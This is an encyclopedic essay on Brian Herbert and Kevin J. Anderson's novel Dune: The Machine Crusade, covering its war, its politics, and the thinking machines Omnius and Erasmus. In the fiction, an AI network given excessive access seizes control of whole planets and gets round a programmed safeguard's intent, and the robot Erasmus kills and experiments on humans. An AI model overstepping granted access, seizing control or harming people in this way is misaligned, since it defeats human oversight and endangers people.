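# Dune: The Machine Crusade and its war against thinking machines

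## The novel and the course of its war

*Dune: The Machine Crusade* is a science fiction novel by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, which Tor Books published in the United States on 16 September 2003. It is set in the universe that Brian Herbert's father, Frank Herbert, created for *Dune* (1965), more than 10,000 years before the events of that book. It is the second volume of the Legends of Dune trilogy, which follows a single war between humans and machines. *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002) covers the start of the war, and *Dune: The Battle of Corrin* (2004) covers its end. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Battle of Corrin* calls the conflict century-long. *The Machine Crusade* covers thirteen years of it, from 177 to 164 B.G. ("before Guild" in the series' calendar). Publishers Weekly's review of *The Machine Crusade* counted the 624-page book as Brian Herbert and Anderson's fifth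 collaboration. They also wrote a short story, "Whipping Mek", which Brian Herbert's website, Brian Herbert Novels, describes as a bridge between the first and second volumes.

In Frank Herbert's own novels the war is ancient history. His characters live in an empire without computers, where making or owning a thinking machine (a computer or robot with a mind of its own) carries the death penalty and scripture forbids making "a machine in the likeness of a human mind". These rules stem from a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad, which Herbert mentions in only a few scattered lines. The Goodreads description of the first prequel refers to "tantalizing hints and clues", and a web essay, *Dune notes*, argues that these never pointed to a robot uprising bent on extermination. The prequels depict exactly such an enemy in Omnius, a computer intelligence that rules the Synchronized Worlds and has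 a copy of itself on each planet it governs. The League of Nobles, an alliance of free human planets, fights it.

### Twenty-four years without a decision

*Historie Duny* (Herbert and Anderson, 2024), the Czech edition of the novel, opens with a fictional narrator, Naam the Elder. He introduces himself as the first official historian of the Jihad and expects his honesty to anger his superiors. He tells his readers to start with the "Manifesto of Protest" by Rendik Tolu-Far, and mentions in passing that the human authorities' Jihad Police, or Jipol, confiscated it.

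Tolu-Far writes as a man sick of the war. He counts billions of human dead, including colonists and the machines' slaves, and remarks that nobody bothers to count the wrecked machines. The revolt began twenty-four years earlier, after the robot Erasmus killed Serena Butler's infant son. The League then used atomic weapons to destroy Earth, which was a Synchronized World at the time. The bombardment hurt Omnius, but it also killed every human still living on Earth and made the planet uninhabitable for centuries. In Tolu-Far's view, it was only the prelude to a longer war. The machines can always build more fighters. He offers no remedy, and ends by asking what chance there is of an agreement with Omnius and observing that thinking machines never tire or forget.

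Four people matter most on the human side. Serena Butler, who campaigned against slavery before the war, is now Priestess of the Jihad and its symbol. Iblis Ginjo, who now calls himself Grand Patriarch and speaks in Serena's name, drove slave gangs on Earth as a trustee, a human who serves the machines in return for privileges. Xavier Harkonnen, the father of Serena's murdered child, is a dutiful and rather unbending general. His friend and fellow general Vorian Atreides grew up among the machines. Vorian's father, Agamemnon, leads the Titans, humans who conquered an earlier empire with the help of machines. They had their brains moved into mechanical bodies and then lost power to Omnius.

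The first battle illustrates the stalemate. Above the planet IV Anbus, five human warships face a robot fleet ten times as large. The robots cannot break the humans' energy shields, but they have too many ships for the humans to wear down. Each time the fleets pass each other in orbit, the machines fire between twenty and thirty useless shots, and Vorian's crews bet their rations on the total. The League's wider position is worse. For seven years Omnius has been picking off the weakly defended Unallied Planets, which belong to neither side, and Vorian has noticed that its conquests are closing around the League. The League has retaken one of them, Tyndall. In its description of the novel, Tor Publishing Group says Serena's forces have made "only slight gains".

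On IV Anbus the generals meet inhabitants who do not want to be saved. They are Zenshiites, a pacifist religious sect whose ancestors left the League centuries ago. Their elder, Rhengalid, asks Xavier where his warships were a few months earlier, when slavers from the planet Tlulax carried off healthy young men and women, and whether human tyrants are any better than robot ones. Xavier has no good answer. He did not know of the raid, yet he is there only because one of those slavers spotted a robot scout while hunting captives and warned the League. He replies that the Zenshiites must choose a side, and tells Vorian in private that he would rather flatten every building on the planet than let Omnius have it. The villagers give a poisoned drink to the soldiers who have hidden artillery in their empty houses. By morning the men can barely stand and somebody has torn the cables out of the guns.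 This is foolish with a robot army a few hours away, but Herbert and Anderson have given the villagers a grievance that the League never addresses.

### Who runs the Jihad

For the first thirteen years of the war, the League's Parliament ran it directly and badly. Its members argued for so long over Ellram and Peridot Colony that the machines had wiped out whole protectorates before any rescue arrived. Iblis then proposed a smaller body, the Jihad Council, to take charge of everything that directly concerned the war. The proposal had merit, and Parliament approved it by a large majority. But ten years later the Council also decides what happens to refugees, distributes supplies, and imposes tariffs and taxes, and Parliament has never voted on these added powers.

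When Muñoza Chen, the delegate of a remote planet, asks in open session where this expansion will stop, Iblis wins the chamber over with a joke about bureaucracy. Privately, he plans to have Yorek Thurr, the head of the Jipol, look into her past. He reflects that Thurr could fabricate proof that she is in league with the machines, or that she might turn out to have poor health. Some delegates secretly work for Iblis and clog the sessions with trade disputes, so that Parliament looks useless and more business goes to the Council. In the same session, he reads out an ancient stone inscription that promises paradise after a thousand years of torment, and declares that the thousand years are over. He translated it with the help of Kwyna, a cogitor (a human brain kept alive in a tank and devoted to philosophy). When she objects that the text is incomplete and that more war means more deaths, he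 thanks her and carries on.

The fear used to justify the secret police has some basis. According to *Iblis Ginjo*, an entry in a fan-written encyclopaedia of the series, Iblis founded the Jipol in 193 B.G., after Thurr reported that humans loyal to Omnius were passing false information to the League. Such spies exist. Erasmus tells Omnius that the machines have placed a few trustees on League planets, and observes with satisfaction that the humans now suspect nearly every neighbour, which can only hurt them. Tolu-Far had seen that a politician could exploit this suspicion, and wrote of the thousands under arrest that "so many of them are the Grand Patriarch's political enemies". In the worst case, Iblis himself arranged attempts on Serena's life. After one of them, Thurr found traces of machine technology among the dead assassin's belongings, and Iblis moved Serena behind the walls of a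 religious retreat, supposedly for her safety, with a female guard of his own choosing.

For much of the book, Serena leads the holy war in name only. Publishers Weekly calls her Iblis's unwitting political puppet. Her mother, Livia, comes close to telling her this when she remarks that Serena defends the next offensive in almost the same words Iblis has just used in his speech.

### Ix, Poritrin and Arrakis

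The first large human success is the freeing of Ix, a heavily industrialised Synchronized World. Agents of the Jihad had been smuggling recordings of Serena's speeches onto the machine planets, and sabotage was heaviest on Ix, where the rebels hid in natural caves. Omnius sent the Titan Xerxes, who had volunteered to crush them because a disorganised rabble looked safer to him than an army. Xavier took the planet in 175 B.G., unaware that another Titan, Hecate, had turned the battle in his favour. According to *Iblis Ginjo*, Hecate had long been absent from events when she met Iblis and Thurr, who were travelling to another planet at the time, and offered to work secretly for the League. Thurr at once murdered the young Jipol recruit who was with them, so that only he and Iblis would know.

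The victory at Ix also brought Serena back into politics. Public support for the war was fading, and Kwyna had warned her about what was going on around her. She claimed the leadership of the Jihad Council. Iblis suggested that they marry and run the war together, but she refused.

The war next moves to Poritrin, a League planet that depends on slavery. Its nobles gave up complex technology long ago because it reminded them of thinking machines, and for centuries they have used captives to do the work. Most of these captives come from the same pacifist sects as the people of IV Anbus. Xavier repeats the League's justification to Rhengalid, saying that the sects refused to fight the machines at the very beginning, that billions of people lost their freedom as a result, and that many believe the sects owe humanity a debt. This argument is worthless as a justification for enslaving people born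 centuries later, but it explains how officers who talk sincerely of liberation can accept ships built by slaves.

Ishmael, the slave whose story the novel follows, was a boy when raiders took him from his home planet. He keeps his head down and recites scripture to the other slaves in the evenings. The owners have allowed him a wife, Ozza, and two daughters because their statistics show that married slaves work harder and give less trouble, a calculation Omnius could also have made. Ishmael's childhood friend Aliid had a wife and a newborn son, until a foreman caught him pouring salt into the fuel of a mining machine and the owners sent him to the other side of the planet. Aliid has not seen his wife or son since. Both men now work in shipyards in a river delta, riveting hull plates for a new fleet, and nobody has told them what it is for. Aliid rivets carelessly. When Ishmael asks whether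 this might kill the crews, Aliid says he will apologise to them in hell. Oddly, the foremen also tolerate bad work.

The fleet is a bluff. Vorian, who planned it, knows that robot warships retreat only when they are statistically certain they cannot win, so he sets out to make their odds look hopeless. Xavier doubts it will work, but when the machines come to Poritrin, the decoys help drive them off. Ishmael then petitions the planet's ruler, Lord Niko Bludd, for better conditions and some recognition of what the slaves have done. Bludd punishes him by taking him from his family and sending him to work in Norma Cenva's laboratories.

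Norma is a mathematical genius whose patron, the celebrated inventor Tio Holtzman, takes the credit for her discoveries. Her work has contributed to the shields that protect the League's ships, and she is now building a ship that would "fold" space to travel between stars instantly. She leaves Poritrin just before the slaves revolt. Ishmael refuses to kill, while Aliid wants revenge, and this disagreement has already ended their friendship. During the fighting, Aliid fires a laser weapon at an energy shield, unaware that the two react together. The explosion destroys Holtzman's laboratories, and Bludd's troops eventually put down the revolt brutally.

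Ishmael escapes with about a hundred others, including his elder daughter, Chamal, and they are the only League slaves in the book who gain their freedom. They force a slave trader, Tuk Keedair, to fly them out in Norma's prototype, and he takes them to the desert planet Arrakis. They nearly die there before followers of an outlaw named Selim Wormrider, who share their religion, take them in. The two groups become the Free Men of Arrakis, ancestors of the desert fighters called Fremen in *Dune*.

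Xerxes captures and tortures Norma, and the torture awakens mental powers she inherited from her mother, a telepath. Afterwards she imagines great ships that can carry goods and people anywhere in an instant. In 164 B.G. the company of her partner, Aurelius Venport, agrees to let the Jihad use the technology in exchange for a permanent patent. Iblis points out during the negotiations that every other means of travel would become obsolete, but he gives way to Serena on condition that the monopoly begins only after the war. The Spacing Guild, which controls all travel between the stars in *Dune*, grows out of this agreement.

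### The truce

A misunderstanding leads to peace. Serena visits the Ivory Tower Cogitors, a secluded group of philosopher-brains on the planet Hessra, and urges them to join the human cause. After considering her words, they instead propose a truce between Omnius and the League.

By then many people in the League would welcome peace, and protesters have stood at the shrine of Serena's son with banners demanding it at any cost. Serena and Iblis fear that a tired population will accept a bad peace and never resume the war. She volunteers to go as ambassador to Corrin, the chief planet of the Synchronized Worlds, officially to settle the terms. In fact she and Iblis have agreed that she will provoke Omnius into killing her, so that her martyrdom will rally people to war as her son's did thirty-seven years before.

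On Corrin, Serena demands that Omnius release all its human slaves. Omnius answers that this is not part of the truce, and she keeps baiting it. When Erasmus, whom she had believed destroyed on Earth, walks in, she throws herself at him. Omnius orders the whole embassy executed. But Erasmus, who has read a good deal of human history, sees Serena smiling. He stops the executioners and explains to Omnius that she came to die. The plan has failed, so Niriem, the chief of Serena's guard, who saved her from an assassin's knife in the opening chapters, carries out Iblis's backup order and kills her.

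Iblis still needs the League to believe that the machines killed Serena. His associates among the Tlulaxa, the people of Tlulax, grow a clone of her from cells they took when she visited their planet, and produce pictures of a robot crucifying the clone and burning it piece by piece. A burnt body arrives on a drone that the machines supposedly sent. The League believes all of it and stops talking about a truce.

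The best reason to fear peace is the one Serena gave on Corrin. The truce left the humans of the Synchronized Worlds in slavery, and the free planets would have gained peace by abandoning them. The League was badly placed to make this argument because it kept slaves on Poritrin, though Serena herself had opposed slavery since her youth. The machines' record was another reason to fear peace. The League had lived beside them for centuries in an uneasy armistice, and the first volume of the trilogy opens with an attack on its capital by the machines' cymeks, which are human brains in mechanical bodies.

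But one scene early in the novel suggests that Omnius does not have to destroy humanity. Conferring with the Titans on Corrin, Omnius wonders aloud whether rebellious humans are worth the trouble. It reasons that machines can live on airless moons, so it might take less effort to abandon the planets that humans infest and expand elsewhere. Agamemnon is appalled, since to him this would be defeat, and Juno, another Titan, complains that they have wanted to exterminate the free humans for centuries and that Omnius has never allowed it. Omnius says that this may change, and before the meeting ends it has sent forces to IV Anbus and to Ix. Still, it seems to decide by weighing the effort each option requires, and it would probably keep a truce for as long as that took less effort than fighting. The Titans, who break away from Omnius at the end of the book, would not have been bound by any bargain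 it made.

This evidence suggests the League had good grounds to reject the terms but rather poor grounds to sabotage the talks. Nobody tried to find out what Omnius would have given for an end to the sabotage on its planets. A defender of Serena could cite the plague that Omnius releases in the third volume, which kills 43 per cent of the people it infects, but Omnius is facing destruction by then, so the plague is weak evidence of what it would have done under a truce. The release comes fifty-six years later, and Dune Novels, in its description of *The Battle of Corrin*, presents it as a "last-ditch effort" by a losing side, after the bloodiest decades of the Jihad, which followed Serena's death.

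Iblis had another reason to keep the war going, since his office was unlikely to outlast it. Before the faked execution, he had organised raids on the human planets Chusuk, Rhisso and Balut and blamed the machines. The raids kept up the supply of replacement organs that the Tlulaxa sold for wounded soldiers. In 164 B.G. Xavier learned of the raids and of a plan to raid Caladan next. His own lungs had come from the Tlulaxa after a battle in his youth, as Fandom's *Xavier Harkonnen* records. Xavier did not think a court would punish Iblis, who was Grand Patriarch, and Iblis told him the same. As the two men left Tlulax after a state visit, Xavier took over the controls of their ship and flew it into the sun.

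The League never learned why Xavier had killed Iblis. Iblis became the third of the Jihad's Three Martyrs, alongside Serena and her son, and Xavier was remembered as the traitor who had murdered him. Most of Xavier's descendants gave up the name Harkonnen and called themselves Butler. One grandson, Abulurd, took the old name back after Vorian told him what had happened.

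## How Omnius rules and how its rule fails

### How the machines came to power

Humans created the League's enemy, most of them through laziness. The prologue to *The Butlerian Jihad* describes an Old Empire that had spread from Earth to the stars and then stagnated, leaving few people with any ambition. Efficient machines did their daily work, and people gradually stopped thinking. The machines were still obedient, and they might have stayed so if a group of rebels had not found another use for them.

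Tlaloc, a visionary from a distant star system, led the group. He tried to rouse the public and failed, but a few restless people listened and began meeting in secret to plan the overthrow of the government. Twenty of them led the revolt, and after their victory they called themselves the Titans. Agamemnon was the general and his lover, Juno, the tactician. Xerxes, a former prince, supplied money, according to the fan-written Dune Wiki. The decisive idea came from Barbarossa, a programmer. Robots and computers were everywhere in the Old Empire but had no inclination to fight, so he gave their artificial intelligence some human traits, including the desire to conquer. The group used an army of these machines to take most of the known galaxy.

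Barbarossa's one precaution was to program the machines so that they could not harm the Titans. He seems not to have considered that a machine could take everything the Titans owned without hurting any of them.

The Titans ruled for a century. Tlaloc died in an accident within the first ten years, and his death reminded Agamemnon that he too would die, so the Titans became cymeks. They relied on increasingly complex computers to keep order on their planets. Xerxes cared mostly about pleasure and wanted more free time, so he gave his AI network far too much access to the systems it was helping him run. The Dune Wiki dates this to 1182 B.G. and names the planet as Ix. The network seized Ix, spread to other planets and named itself Omnius. It took control of every Titan planet before the Titans could warn one another.

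Like the citizens of the Old Empire before him, Xerxes handed his work to a machine because it was convenient. Unlike their machines, which had no desires, his had inherited Barbarossa's desire to conquer.

The safeguard held in that Omnius could not kill the Titans. The Dune Wiki describes them in this period as "harmless celebrities" who commissioned statues of themselves and seethed. But Omnius could still give them orders, some of them dangerous. In the attack on the League's capital that opens the first volume, Agamemnon leads a mission that Herbert and Anderson call possibly suicidal. The capital's shields destroy gel circuitry, which computer minds run on, but leave human brains unharmed, so the cymeks have to go in first and knock out the shield generators for the robot fleet waiting behind them. When *The Machine Crusade* begins, only four Titans still serve Omnius. Most of the others,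 including Barbarossa, have died in accidents or been murdered.

### The ranks below Omnius

On Corrin, Omnius talks through loudspeakers and watches through floating cameras that can pick up a whisper. Dante, the Titan who handles administration, finds this reassuring and tells the others that no slave will ever again have the chance to unite the rest, as Iblis did on Earth.

Most robots carry out Omnius's orders, but a few independent robots have minds of their own. They lose this independence if they merge with Omnius, because merging erases their memories and experience, according to Dune Wiki's *Independent robot*. The most prominent is Erasmus. Another is Seurat, who captains an update ship, which carries Omnius's memory between planets.

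The cymeks do the fighting that robots do badly. They can cross the League's shields, and they have some feel for how humans behave. Before the attack on the capital, Omnius insisted on running one simulation after another, while the cymek Agamemnon thought it pointless to plan so precisely against unpredictable people. Most cymeks are "neo-cymeks", who were recruited after the Titans and whom Book Analysis describes as the machines' army. Barbarossa made the first of them more than a hundred years after Omnius took power. Beowulf, one of these first neo-cymeks, was a trustee who had been military dictator of a minor planet and accepted the operation eagerly. An ambitious trustee can therefore hope for something close to immortality.

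Trustees manage the slaves, as Iblis did, and do other work that suits a human. Vorian flew with Seurat and played strategy games against him on long voyages. Seurat had a perfect memory and better logic, but he often failed to foresee Vorian's improvised moves. Trustees live well, but Agamemnon complains that they still listen to Serena's speeches. He has reason to be bitter, since he killed twelve sons for their defects and then lost Vorian, the thirteenth, to the League.

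The slaves are at the bottom, and on Corrin they live in dirty pens. Omnius wants them to work and obey, and it does not understand why they don't. In the council on Corrin, it asks why slaves believe Serena's propaganda without supporting data. Erasmus answers that humans tend to believe what they want to, and go by feelings rather than evidence. Omnius admits it does not know how to keep such information out.

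### One mind on many planets

Omnius needs to install a copy of itself on every planet it conquers, which explains why the robot fleet does not flatten the cities of IV Anbus from orbit, though it easily could. Vorian realizes that Omnius wants the hydroelectric plant and the communications network intact. Both are more primitive than anything the machines would build, but a new copy could use them after some adaptation.

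All copies of Omnius are equal in principle, but one, Omnius Prime, which the Dune Wiki calls "first among equals", has the final say on exploration and foreign policy. Earth's copy held this rank until the League destroyed it, and then Corrin's took over.

The copies stay alike by exchanging memories. An update ship carries a recent copy of one Omnius to another planet in a silvery, hand-sized ball of gel. The ships travel faster than light, but the method is slow, and the Dune Wiki says Omnius put up with it because it had nothing better. Between visits the copies diverge. Earth's Omnius tolerated Erasmus and his theories, for instance, while Corrin's has little patience with him.

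Some of what one copy of Omnius knows never reaches the others. In 203 B.G. the copy on Giedi Prime, a League planet the machines had just captured, sent thousands of probes into unexplored space. Each carried its own Omnius and could build new robots wherever it landed. The League soon retook the planet, and no other copy ever found out about the probes.

The loss of Earth's last update mattered more. When the slaves there revolted, Earth's Omnius began exterminating them and sent a ship with orders for the other Synchronized Worlds to do the same. Vorian captured that ship during the League's attack. Omnius had no faster way to send the orders, so they never arrived, and the slaves on the other planets survived.

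The lost update also protects Erasmus. At the council on Corrin, Agamemnon accuses him of having caused the revolt on Earth with his experiments. Erasmus replies that without Earth's final update nobody can be certain. He is the only machine that remembers a wager he made with Earth's Omnius about the loyalty of its trustees, and he has kept quiet about it. Although Omnius can overhear a whisper on its own planet, it cannot check what a subordinate did on another.

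### Vorian's virus

Seurat captained the captured ship. Vorian could not bear to destroy his old companion, so he shut him down with an electronic scrambler, took the gel sphere and left the ship adrift. The sphere went to the League's capital, where scientists studied it for years and learned something about how the machines plan and react. They kept it in a fortified laboratory whose power lines were not connected to the city's. The Synchronized Worlds, by contrast, routinely received every update.

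Vorian's upbringing had taught him how trusting the machines were. In an interview with the League's forces, he said the weakness of thinking machines is that they believe all the information they receive and act on it. On IV Anbus he proposes that Xavier transmit a false order to withdraw from the planet. When Xavier objects that even a robot would see through this, Vorian tells him to put the message in a difficult mathematical code, because the robots will crack it and then believe what it says.

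The virus was a more ambitious version of the same trick. According to the Dune Wiki, Vorian wrote a program to wipe out Omnius, then found Seurat's ship still drifting more than twenty years after he had abandoned it. He put the sphere back in its compartment with the virus inside. Presumably he had removed the order to exterminate the slaves. Then he woke Seurat, who resumed his route without knowing he was carrying the virus.

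The copies had good reason to accept the delivery. The ship and its captain were genuine, and so was the sphere, apart from the virus. It came from the Omnius that had once ranked first, and it held the memory of Earth's last days, which the Omnius on Corrin had given up as lost. Comparing the sphere with what a copy already knew would have done little to expose the virus, since an update is supposed to contain new information.

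Bela Tegeuse received the virus first, and its political structure soon deteriorated, according to the Dune Wiki. Seurat flew on, spreading the virus at each stop. The damage might have ended at Bela Tegeuse if each planet had had an independent ruler, but the update ships existed to share what one Omnius knew with the others, and they delivered the virus in the same way. Any warning would also have had to travel by ship, and Seurat had a head start.

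The infected sphere eventually reached Corrin, where the machines repaired it. Omnius survived but never trusted updates as much again. In the third volume, more than half a century later, the League has destroyed every other Synchronized World and trapped the remaining machines on Corrin. Two more copies of Omnius take refuge there, one brought by Seurat and the other by Yorek Thurr, the former head of the Jipol, who defected to the machines. Corrin's Omnius is reluctant to merge with either because it fears another virus like Vorian's. The fear is reasonable, since Thurr has tampered with his copy to hide what he had been doing.

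An Omnius that refused updates to avoid infection ended up with rivals. The Dune Wiki describes three versions of Omnius stuck on Corrin with incompatible ideas. Corrin's own Omnius had concluded that it was God. One of the two newcomers wanted to colonise twenty or more neutral planets, but did not explain how to get past the human blockade. The other wanted to throw the entire fleet at the blockade and hope that something survived. The newcomers fought Corrin's Omnius and won.

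Seurat learned deception from Vorian. During the final battle at Corrin, he asked Vorian, his old friend, to lower his ship's shields. Vorian did so out of sentiment, and Seurat opened fire. Vorian then destroyed him.

### The Titans break away

The virus also gave the Titans a chance to attack Omnius. Agamemnon had hoped to do so since before the Jihad began, but he had never seen an opening.

Bela Tegeuse was still recovering from the virus when Hecate, a Titan secretly working for the League, sabotaged the planet and destroyed its Omnius. The other surviving Titans and their neo-cymek followers then seized the planet, and most of the population joined them. The Titans had seen the update system from the inside for a thousand years, and they went on to attack the update ships. They captured Seurat this way, shortly before they moved against the planet Richese. Agamemnon kept him prisoner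 for decades, partly because he hoped to understand his own son.

Barbarossa's safeguard may even have made rebellion less risky for the Titans. Omnius later sent warships against Richese and devastated Bela Tegeuse, so it could still fight the Titans for territory. But neo-cymeks probably lacked this protection, and they would have suffered most of the losses.

Omnius had kept the Titans in line for a thousand years by watching them and denying them any base of their own. But this gave them no reason to be loyal, so it could work only as long as Omnius kept control of every planet within their reach. Omnius could not kill them, found them useful in war, and kept giving them troops. It also took no interest in their grudges, though it depended on Agamemnon and might have been wiser to listen. In the council on Corrin, Agamemnon insists on taking Beowulf to IV Anbus, although he does not need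 him, just because Xerxes has asked for him. Xerxes has to go without Beowulf to Ix, the planet where Xerxes first lost control to Omnius. When Agamemnon and Erasmus blame each other for the revolt on Earth, Omnius says there is enough blame for everyone and that it has no interest in such trivial digressions.

A machine can change sides with far less provocation. The League employs mercenaries from the planet Ginaz, who wear personal energy shields to stop the robots' projectiles and fight the robots at close quarters. They train with Chirox, a captured fighting machine reprogrammed to teach humans. Chirox kills their ageing commander, Zon Noret, in a training accident before Noret has passed on his skills. The mercenaries keep the robot as their teacher, and under its instruction they become the Swordmasters, the League's best fighters against the machines. Barbarossa had done the reverse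 when he turned the Old Empire's servants into its conquerors, although they, like Chirox, had no grievance against their former masters.

### Why keep slaves?

Omnius can build as many robots as it likes, so it is not obvious why it needs slaves. The slaves commit sabotage and listen to enemy propaganda, and on Corrin the machines have to maintain equipment to protect them from poisonous gases that seep from the ground. Anderson himself has doubted that robots would want slaves.

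Omnius has similar doubts, calculating at the council that it can never subdue its slaves completely and will keep losing materials because of them. It lets them live because exterminating all living things would be a great deal of trouble. This explanation is weak, since Earth's Omnius ordered the extermination of its human slaves as soon as they revolted. The need for cymeks is a better explanation, because only a human brain can get through the League's shields. But a small captive population could supply those brains, so this need doesn't explain why Omnius rules whole planets of humans.

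The most convincing explanation for Omnius's invasions is that it grew out of machines Barbarossa had programmed to want conquest, as the prologue to the first volume describes. When Agamemnon objects to its idea of moving to airless moons, Omnius replies that it cares about expansion and efficiency, not grand old-fashioned ideas. Yet it keeps invading inhabited planets when it could take the moons unopposed, which fits Barbarossa's programming better than Omnius's stated motives.

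Erasmus is the exception, because he uses living humans as test subjects. When Earth's Omnius warned him that it would exterminate humanity if people proved too unpredictable, he was dismayed at the prospect of running short of them.

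## Erasmus's experiments on humans

### How Erasmus became independent

According to the Dune Wiki, Erasmus developed a personality of his own after he got lost in a crevasse and spent years there alone with his thoughts. He valued this personality so highly that he asked Omnius not to merge with him. Omnius left him as he was, but Erasmus still worries that it will change its mind.

Erasmus has spent centuries studying people. Herbert and Anderson introduce him in the first volume as he crosses the courtyard of his villa on Corrin in a heavy gold robe, walking with a grace he has copied from humans. His face is a blank metal mirror until he shapes it into an expression. He has similar villas on five planets, along with slave pens, dissecting rooms and medical laboratories. He knows human art, music, philosophy and literature, and he has built a device that imitates the human senses, though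 he would like to feel more than it allows. He hopes to learn how humans differ from machines, and wonders what gives them a soul.

Erasmus also thinks machines could learn from his study of humans. When Omnius talks about the superiority of machines, Erasmus replies that Omnius is overlooking what humans do better, and Omnius begs him not to start another of his lists. At the beginning of *The Battle of Corrin*, Erasmus admires how people overcome adversity in unorthodox ways and wishes machines could do the same. A machine with that ability as well as its own speed and memory would surpass any human.

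Omnius tolerates Erasmus's research because it expects a detailed model that will reliably predict human behaviour, so that it can make humans useful. It keeps asking when the results will be ready, and Erasmus answers that the questions are what attract him. Omnius also remarks that very few humans, perhaps none, are worth keeping, which Erasmus does not like at all.

A dinner in the same chapter illustrates his methods. Erasmus has his slaves serve him a banquet because he wants to know why rich people eat with such ceremony and prefer some foods to others that are just as nourishing. He theorizes that people make up for their short lives with intense sensations. He tastes each dish with a probe. He detects human saliva in a berry tart and wonders whether it is part of the recipe or a slave spat in it.

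Then the chef clumsily scratches Erasmus's leg with a carving knife. Omnius asks whether Erasmus is going to kill the man. Erasmus puts the knife down, and the chef sighs with relief. Erasmus explains that single humans are easy to kill, but the species is harder to deal with because people under threat band together and become more dangerous. He adds that it is sometimes best to surprise them. He picks up the knife and drives it through the chef's breastbone. He considers copying the dying man's look of disbelief, decides he will never need it, and tastes the blood instead.

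Erasmus thinks of himself as a generous master. He gave his outdoor workers protective goggles because Corrin's sun had blinded many slaves. But he regards the slaves as resources and looks after them as he might look after laboratory equipment.

### Serena Butler and the first wager

In 203 B.G. the machines captured Serena Butler on Giedi Prime and sent her to Erasmus's household on Earth. An examination on her arrival showed she was pregnant. She spent almost two years at his villa, tending the gardens and answering his questions. The Dune Wiki calls her a stubborn but enlightening subject. Erasmus told her they had a great deal in common because both had independent minds.

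After her son, Manion, was born, Serena had less time for Erasmus. The child's presence troubled him. After long thought, he concluded that she would be better off without children, so he sterilised her and threw eleven-month-old Manion from a high balcony.

Erasmus noticed that the baby was taking up Serena's attention, treated this as a disturbance to his study, and killed the child. After nearly two years of observing Serena, he had no idea what her son meant to her, and he did not foresee that she would fight. In her fury she destroyed a guard robot. The slaves around her were already restless, and Iblis Ginjo led thousands of them in a revolt against the machines. Erasmus had explained over dinner that humans band together under threat, but he seems not to have considered that killing one child might unite people who were not related to the child.

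Erasmus had also been encouraging disloyalty on purpose, because his first wager with Omnius was over whether he could make a loyal human rebel. Iblis was a trustee with every reason to stay loyal, so the revolt won Erasmus the wager, but it also led to the destruction of Earth. Agamemnon had good grounds for blaming Erasmus at the council on Corrin, although the machines had kept slaves for a thousand years and would probably have faced a revolt sooner or later. The wager was also a badly run experiment. Erasmus had provoked the same population in two ways at about the same time, so he could not tell how much of the revolt was due to his plotting and how much to the murder.

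In *The Machine Crusade*, Erasmus has learned something about human emotion from his experiments. When the Titan Xerxes boasts to the council of having crushed centres of resistance, Erasmus objects that repression only makes the slaves more discontented. With a wistful look on his face, he describes how they listen to recordings of Serena's speeches and regard her as a goddess they would follow to their deaths. By the time Serena comes to Corrin, he can tell from a smile that she wants to die. But he never understands what he has taken from her. She tells her mother that Erasmus has robbed her of the capacity to love, and she still often kneels before a crystal coffin that holds her son's restored body.

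### The feral boy

The central experiment of *The Machine Crusade* also begins with a bet by Omnius that Erasmus will never turn a feral child into a logical human being. Erasmus gladly accepts and picks a blond boy from the slave pens of Corrin who looks wilder and dirtier than the others. The Dune Wiki gives the boy's birth year as 185 B.G., which would make him about eight when the novel opens.

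Erasmus names the boy Gilbertus Albans because it sounds important, and he hopes the boy will grow into the name. He spends the first few years driving out the boy's feral habits, partly with drugs. He also tries kindness and rewards, but these fail. The boy begins to improve when Erasmus switches to strict supervision and punishment.

Erasmus next trains Gilbertus's mind, teaching him to think logically and to organise his thoughts as a computer organises data. Gilbertus learns to remember everything, recite any observation on request, calculate at great speed and follow several lines of thought at once. In the later novel *Mentats of Dune* (Herbert and Anderson, 2014), he is a headmaster. Before greeting a visiting prince, he runs through everything he knows about the man, including the names of his wife and four children, so quickly that the visitors don't notice a pause. His students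 practise by memorising the stars and by crossing a swamp on stepping-stones hidden under the water.

By this point Erasmus has won the bet, but he continues the experiment. He has Gilbertus exercise until his body is as near perfect as possible, and nicknames him "Mentat", a word he makes up from "mentor", "mentee" and "mentation" (thinking). When Gilbertus is about twenty, Erasmus gives him a treatment that greatly extends his life, without asking Omnius for permission.

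Gilbertus has come to think of Erasmus as his father, and Erasmus, to his own surprise, has become attached to him. Publishers Weekly wished the novel had given the pair more room, and the uncomfortable side of their relationship deserved it. Erasmus's greatest fear is that Omnius will replace his personality with its own, yet he did something similar to Gilbertus when Gilbertus was a child, using drugs and punishment to erase the boy's personality and training him to think like a machine. Gilbertus seems grateful, but little remains of the boy he was before, who might have objected.

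### What the bet proves

Erasmus won fairly. Omnius had said that no amount of effort would be enough, so a single success refuted the claim. Erasmus also made the test harder by choosing the wildest boy he could find.

It is much less clear why the training worked. Erasmus tried kindness and then discipline on the same boy, who might have settled down anyway as he got older. The earlier kindness might also have made him more willing to accept the discipline. According to the Dune Wiki, Gilbertus acquired his abilities by emulating Erasmus, whom he considered his father. If so, the boy's affection may explain much of the improvement credited to the punishments. Erasmus could have looked into this by raising one child strictly from the start and another kindly throughout. This would have been cruel, but he had other children available and no scruples about using them.

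Gilbertus may also have been unusually gifted. A separate Dune Wiki entry on the Mentats states that Erasmus took him out of the pens after he had shown a computer-like ability to calculate. If so, Erasmus discovered a prodigy, and the training matters less. This account is hard to reconcile with the bet, which would have been pointless if the boy had already shown such a talent. But even if Erasmus chose him only for his wildness, he may have picked a gifted child by luck, and with one subject there is no way to know.

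The result also does not give Omnius what it had been asking for. A robot has trained Gilbertus since childhood, so his behavior is very weak evidence of how millions of untrained slaves will behave. A model based on him would have failed to predict any of the revolts.

The chapter that introduces Erasmus opens with a question from his laboratory notes about whether the subject or the observer has the greater influence. In this experiment, each influenced the other. Erasmus began it to win a bet against Omnius, but he came to want his subject to do well, as a father would for his son, and this made him a poor judge of the subject's progress. He knew about this kind of bias, having told Omnius that superiority depends on who is looking and that people often reach that judgment by ignoring whatever does not fit their preconceptions.

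The change in Erasmus may be the most valuable result of the project. He had set out to understand human feelings but had only learned to imitate them. Raising Gilbertus gave him a feeling he had not expected.

### The first Mentat

According to the Dune Wiki, Frank Herbert's last Dune novel, *Chapterhouse: Dune*, credits Gilbertus Albans with founding the Mentats, the humans who do the work of computers in an empire that has banned them. Brian Herbert and Anderson made the robot Erasmus his teacher, so in their version the Mentats owe their skill to a thinking machine.

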